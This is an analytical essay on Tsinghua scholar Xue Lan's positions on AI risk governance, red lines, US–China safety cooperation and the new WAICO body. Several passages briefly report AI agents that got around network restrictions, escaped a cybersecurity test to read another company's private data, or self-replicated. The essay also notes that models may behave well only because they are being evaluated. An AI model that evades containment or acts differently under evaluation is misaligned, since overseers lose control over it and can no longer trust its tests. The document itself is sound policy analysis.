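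- make developers prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits
- hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented
- prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if their abilities became worrying

This is much tougher than the agile governance Xue usually recommends, though his exception for clear danger to the public could cover it. To deal with dangers that become clear too late, the paper also proposes rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability and relax if progress slows, so officials would not have to recognise an emergency while it was happening. Xue may not support every line of a joint paper, but he was still associating himself with it in 2026, when Yicai described it as a call for a "safety brake".

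The Chinese translation supplied by Xue's institute is milder in places than the English text he signed. The two are printed side by side in 清华大学公共管理学院's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), on the website of Tsinghua's public policy school. The Chinese leaves out the English text's call for regulators to mandate whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It also says only that governments should manage the development of the most capable systems, while the English says they must be prepared to "license" it. The translation is loose elsewhere too, so these differences may be due to carelessness.

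### Has he called for a pause?

In an interview with People's Daily, Xue insisted on ultimate human control of AI. When the interviewer remarked that self-improving AI would take human beings out of the loop, he answered, "That is a stage that must be avoided." He also said that more of the industry was asking about a general pause in frontier AI, and that concern was growing that frontier models "may already have entered a dangerous phase", but he was reporting other people's opinions. He has not called for a general pause himself in any of these talks.

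So he rejects one outcome without saying how governments should prevent it. A pause is one possible method. The Science paper proposes a narrower one, in which governments would stop a particular system when its abilities are alarming.

OpenAI suspended training of its latest models in September after an agent got around network restrictions. Science and Technology Daily ran an article titled *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("With Frequent Loss-of-Control Incidents, Does AI Development Need to Slow Down?", 2026).

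Zeng Yi has linked Xue to a stronger demand. According to Pekingnology's transcript, he spoke on Capitol Hill of a statement on superintelligence "raised by the colleagues here, like Max, Professor Lan Xue, and me". "Max" was the physicist Max Tegmark. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute organised a public statement in October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task.

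The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

Xue's signature remains unconfirmed. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin as Chinese signatories but did not mention him. MIRI's memo, intended to collect encouraging statements from China, lists Zeng's signatures on two earlier letters but none by Xue. Neither document is presented as complete. Zeng was speaking in his second language, and "raised" could mean that Xue wrote, signed or merely supported the statement. Xue does not correct him in the transcript, but Sanders's next question to Xue was about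 something else. It is fair to say that Zeng described Xue as a supporter, but the evidence does not show that Xue has demanded a ban.

Even if Xue signed the statement against building superintelligence, that would not show that he wants all frontier AI work to stop. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary on the statement's launch, interprets the demand as forbidding only steps with a substantial chance of directly leading to superintelligence. But the closer frontier models come to superintelligence, the less this differs from a pause on frontier work.

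### Can AI be both slow to spread and urgently dangerous?

Xue's views could be seen as inconsistent. If language models are like early car engines, which had to wait for roads and traffic laws, society should have plenty of time to adapt. But if AI might soon improve itself beyond human understanding, his argument against technological determinism does not apply, because a self-improving system could determine what happens without waiting for hospitals to settle their liability rules.

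The two claims concern different places. Benefits and systemic risks depend on how widely society uses AI, but self-improvement would happen inside a developer's laboratory, possibly before the public had used the model. Recent accidents show that a model can do damage without wide adoption. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, Zheng (2026) describes agents that escaped a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, entered the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face and read private data.

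Xue's rejection of determinism also helps explain why he thinks people can still act. Companies decide whether to let AI run their research, and governments can decide what to permit. He told People's Daily that society cannot simply let itself be "pushed along by companies developing large AI models". Because he rejects determinism, he can at least treat a pause as a choice and need not regard it as futile. His argument would fail only once a cycle of AI self-improvement was beyond the control of companies and governments, which is the stage he wants to avoid.

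Slow adoption creates a problem for policy, because the same government has to speed up AI in hospitals and perhaps slow it down in laboratories. Zheng draws on the American analyst Daniel Castro to argue that governments should weigh the harm from delayed use as well as the harm from accidents. He thinks a few incidents under test conditions cannot justify suspending all AI research and applications. This is a good argument against a general pause but a much weaker one against limiting only self-improvement, since a hospital can use an existing model to read scans without any AI designing its own successor.

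### Could anyone verify a red line?

Yicai reports that Xue suggested technical red lines, limits on AI capability or behaviour that no developer may cross, resembling the international safety norms on nuclear non-proliferation. Chinese and Western scientists had proposed several in 2024, including one against autonomous replication or improvement. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* reports that they believed governments and developers could enforce these limits with better governance and safety methods. Xue is on the list of people in the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the meetings that produced those red lines.

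The nuclear comparison is weakest when it comes to inspection. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, physical and measurable. AI self-improvement could take place on the same computers as ordinary research, and it has no obvious starting point. Engineers were already using AI to help write programs and design chips when the Science paper appeared. If the rule is that humans must take part, a company could comply by having one engineer approve changes that nobody understands.

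Xue and his co-authors also wrote that tests of a finished model can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model may behave differently in a slightly different setting or after further training. It might also behave well because it is being evaluated. Researchers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a red line. A 2024 Chinese paper was titled *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, as The Cognitive Revolution noted, and developers continued their work.

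The best reply is to inspect how a model is developed as well as the model itself. Training a frontier model takes large data centres that are hard to hide, and auditors inside a company could see how much of its research AI was doing and who could stop it. The Science paper also recommends large safety margins, which would mean halting well before the line. These measures would be less certain than weighing plutonium, and they would miss a small group that found a way to improve models with little computing power. But they could catch the largest developers, who are the most likely to reach the line first.

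Safety margins also rule out some work that would have been safe, though, so a developer who respects them loses ground to one who does not. Miailhe told Zhang that if even one side refuses to accept limits, the others have little reason to slow down.

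## How does he think rival countries can cooperate on AI?

Xue thinks China and the United States can cooperate on a few safety problems while remaining rivals in almost everything else. In 2026 the two governments began to do roughly that. His explanation of why global AI governance works badly is convincing, but his plan for fixing it assigns some jobs to more than one body.

### Why so many efforts achieve so little

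At WAIC in July 2024, Xue said that "no single regulatory body can manage AI alone" (Shine, *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance*, 2024). A year later, he presented a report there that described fragile consensus, weak enforcement and uneven execution (Institute for AI International Governance, *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"*, 2025). By July 2026, he thought countries had stopped arguing about whether to govern AI and had to work out how.

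Xue proposes a network rather than a single regulator. According to the host's summary of his interview with The Trajectory, the UN would set frameworks among nations, while companies, safety institutes and industry associations would do much of the rest. But a network with nobody in charge can easily duplicate work or leave it undone. On Capitol Hill in April 2026, Xue listed the AI summits, the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue, and regional and bilateral initiatives, and called them "fragmented". He blamed uncertainty about AI's risks, slow rulemaking and the geopolitical rivalry that keeps the major AI countries from designing safeguards together.

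He gives more detail in his October 2026 essay, where he writes that the UN is good at hearing everyone's views but lacks the resources to act on them. In his view, the summits still produce talk rather than action after four rounds, and companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. He argues that AI governance lacks a middle layer with both the legitimacy to make decisions and the power to carry them out.

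Safety research has split too. Xue complains that the international network of government AI safety institutes is not inclusive and that India is preparing a separate one for the developing countries of the Global South. Each country tests models in its own way, so the results are hard to compare.

Rivalry seems to be the most important of the causes Xue gives. Friendly countries also face uncertain risks and slow legislation, but they can at least share what they know.

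### His case to Senator Sanders

The Capitol Hill panel of 29 April lasted about 75 minutes and also included Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. In the version published by the Institute for AI International Governance, Sanders reminded Xue that he had called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" in a lecture. Sanders did not name the lecture, and its date and place are unconfirmed.

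Xue said that the story of an AI race between the United States and China was inaccurate. The leading companies are American and Chinese today, he said, but disruptive innovation could change that entirely. He sees a contest among companies worldwide to build models that perform well and are safe.

He then proposed "safe zones", areas where the two countries have a common interest despite their rivalry. Safety is one such area, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", in Pekingnology's transcript. Scientists could work together on standards and safety technology, and the institute's version adds emergency protocols. His 2025 report had recommended "security zones" for major powers. This is probably the same idea, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

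Xue also asked both powers to narrow the AI divide, which separates the few countries and companies that have advanced AI from everyone else.

His claim about the race is the weakest part of this case. Three months later he told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to develop the largest models, and in his essay he calls them the only two countries with the full set of AI technologies. So it is fair, for now, to describe the race as one between two countries. A worldwide contest among companies would also be no easier to govern, because more parties would have to accept any limit.

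The argument about shared safety does not depend on it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while competing to build missiles, because neither wanted an accidental war.

A common interest may not be enough, though. The headline of Xue's November interview calls AI governance a global public good, and economists expect countries to provide too little of such goods because each can benefit without contributing. If an American company delays a model for extra testing, it bears the whole cost, while people in China get part of the benefit. Each side therefore needs some way to check that the other is also contributing.

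### The critics

Before the panel began, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent wrote that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported.

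In the transcript, Xue proposes that China and the United States work together directly, and he mentions the UN only among the efforts that have fallen short. Pekingnology quotes a Washington Post editorial, "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", as saying that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the UN in creating guardrails, which does not describe Xue's position well.

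Bessent's objection is more serious, because a safety standard can favour the companies that already meet it, and Xue advises one of the competing governments. Americans would be right to ask whether a proposed rule would slow their companies more than Chinese ones. But Xue suggested that the two countries write standards together, not that China set them.

Bessent himself was soon discussing AI safety with China. On 14 May, during the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, he said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", Lawder reported for Reuters. Bessent believed that the United States' lead in the AI race had made China interested and the talks possible. Xue also favoured talks, but he wanted to drop the story of a race first.

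### What the two governments have done since

China and the US held an official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which Sun (2026) describes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* as the first of its kind. At their May 2026 summit, they agreed to start talking again. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

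Xi visited the White House a few days later. The governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, with another round to follow in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the American one promises the next round "by November 2026" rather than in November.

Xue's essay appeared on 8 October, but he seems to have written it before this summit, because he treats the first round of dialogue as still to come. He expected a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models to be an early priority. He saw this as a technical matter that could build basic trust. He was right about the priority, though the American proposal may already have been public when he wrote.

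As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government may also delay reporting an accident at its best laboratory, because the report would reveal a weakness to its main rival. I expect prompt warnings mainly when the danger could cross the border anyway, as when criminals steal a model.

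*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

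The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It remains unconfirmed whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place.

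These results support Xue's idea of safe zones better than his advice about the race. The two governments found a few subjects they could discuss while Bessent kept insisting that America must stay ahead.

### The plan in the October essay

Xue's longer-term plan divides the work among several layers.

| Body | Job in Xue's plan |
|---|---|
| United Nations | Broad legitimacy; helping countries build AI skills and institutions |
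| International standards bodies and national research institutes | Technical standards; mutual recognition of safety tests |
| Major powers, alone or in small groups | The most politically sensitive subjects |
| WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai | Mutual recognition of safety tests; training with open-source models |

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts a safety test done in another instead of repeating it. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this with chemicals since 1981, provided the laboratories follow common rules. Xue thinks countries agree on mutual recognition more than on any other area of AI safety, and that its political sensitivity is manageable.

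The most original part of the plan is what he calls "interface rules", which settle how a decision in one layer takes effect in another. He asks how a UN process would recognise a test standard from the International Organization for Standardization, and how an agreement between great powers would become a rule for everyone. He does not answer these questions, but he warns that without answers, dividing the work would only make the fragmentation worse.

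Suppose a Chinese company releases an open model, one that anyone can download and run, and Kenya's health ministry wants to use it in hospitals. The standards body has written a 200-task test of whether a model can break into computer networks, and a model fails if it completes more than 10 tasks. An approved laboratory in Shanghai runs the test, the model completes 6, and the laboratory issues a certificate. Kenya accepts the certificate under the mutual recognition agreement, with help from officials trained by a UN programme.

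A month later, the laboratory gives the model better software tools, and the model completes 60 tasks. China warns the United States through the bilateral channel, and both begin protecting their own networks. The channel does not oblige either country to tell Kenya, whose hospitals still have a valid certificate for a model that both governments know is dangerous. An interface rule would suspend the certificate automatically and set a deadline for warning the countries that relied on it. Other rules would have to settle who approves laboratories, which version of a model a certificate covers, and when the certificate expires.

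The example also shows why countries can accept one another's failed test results more easily than passes. When a laboratory finds a dangerous ability, others can confirm it by repeating the steps. A pass doesn't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, as the Science paper Xue signed warned, and a government may not want to embarrass its leading company by reporting a failure. Countries could therefore begin by accepting only one another's failed results.

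Secrecy makes mutual recognition even harder. The Carnegie Endowment supports exchanges on testing, such as how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But it says neither side should reveal how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Outsiders would need some of that information to judge whether a test for biological weapons was any good. Mutual recognition should therefore be easier for ordinary products than for the dangers Xue most wants it to address, such as AI-designed weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control.

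### Does WAICO complement the UN?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is an intergovernmental body that China initiated. Twenty-nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

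According to Xue's essay, eight more countries have since joined, bringing membership to 37. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a post on an independent writer's page, reports that in November a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman referred to 38 founding members and said China had ratified the agreement. The spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that most members had not yet done so.

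Xue told People's Daily that it was "a complete misconception" to think WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. He said that because the UN has 193 members, it can bring countries together and put moral pressure on those that refuse to act, while WAICO will turn ideas into practical work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

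WAICO may duplicate the UN's work, even though it does not openly challenge the UN. Xue treats capacity building as the UN's core job, but the Chinese spokesman named capacity building in the Global South as a focus of WAICO. Xue also assigns mutual recognition of tests to both standards bodies and WAICO. He may mean that standards bodies would write the tests and WAICO's members would agree to accept the results, which would be sensible. But he does not say so, and he has already complained that the world has too many overlapping bodies.

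WAICO also doesn't clearly provide the middle layer he says is missing. Its published aims are to promote cooperation and governance, which falls short of the power to enforce decisions. It also has much less legitimacy than the UN because it has only 38 members, apparently not including the United States. It could still be useful by training officials or running a shared testing laboratory, since neither requires enforcement power.

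### The AI divide

Xue told Sanders it would be "frightening" if a few countries and companies held the most powerful tool and everyone else had nothing. In the essay he says that computing power, data, models and skilled people are concentrated in a few places. He also worries that because models learn mostly from English and a few other languages, people elsewhere may find that AI defines their cultures for them. He sees the demand for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control, as a defence against technological colonialism.

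At WAIC on 18 July 2026 he presented an attempt to measure the gap, the World AI Capacity Index. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft covering 92 countries. It defines capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. The draft combines six things:

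- knowledge creation
- technology diffusion
- value generation
- strategic governance
- regulatory capacity
- adaptive learning

This definition fits Xue's view that using AI well matters as much as inventing it. A country with no frontier model could do well if its hospitals and schools used other people's models effectively. According to the draft, countries differed greatly, and in many of them AI was developing faster than governance.

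The index warrants caution because its ranking depends on how much weight it gives to very different things, and there is no natural way to weigh research output against good regulation. It also covers 92 countries, fewer than half of the UN's members. The missing countries probably include many poor ones with little data, in which case the index understates the divide.

Xue's main remedy is to share open models and train people to use them. Open models would let countries adapt AI to their own languages without asking a foreign company's permission. But they also make safety harder, because developers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Xue wants both wider access and firm safety limits, but he does not explain which open models would be too dangerous to share.

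### Is he fair to China and the United States?

In the essay, Xue credits China with filling a gap in safety governance as others retreat. He accuses the unnamed technology power, plainly the United States, of using the language of governance to disguise a technological blockade. He also criticises its plan to export complete packages of American AI, saying this would leave poorer countries dependent.

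Some of this is accurate. Semafor described Washington as "obsessed with US-China tech competition", Axios found that both parties treated AI as a race, and the chip restrictions are real. But Xue gives no weight to the American case for them, which is that advanced chips could strengthen China's armed forces and that some Chinese companies have taken technology from American laboratories. He also overlooks American state laws on frontier developers, even though those laws are binding and the Chinese commitments he praised to Sanders are voluntary.

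John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association, said at WAIC in 2025 that the United States was fixated on the race while "China builds frameworks". He was speaking at a forum run by Xue's institute, and his association helped to organise the next one, so his apparent support for Xue's view may not be independent.

Xue's charge about dependence also applies partly to China. He told People's Daily that Chinese companies could grow by installing AI systems and infrastructure in developing countries, and in his essay he proposes building training around Chinese models. Open models leave users freer than a closed American service would, but a country would lose some of that freedom if it relied on Chinese engineers and data centres to run them.

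He was also too pessimistic about Washington. In the same interview, published at the end of July, he said there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present", but Bessent proposed the alert system less than two months later.
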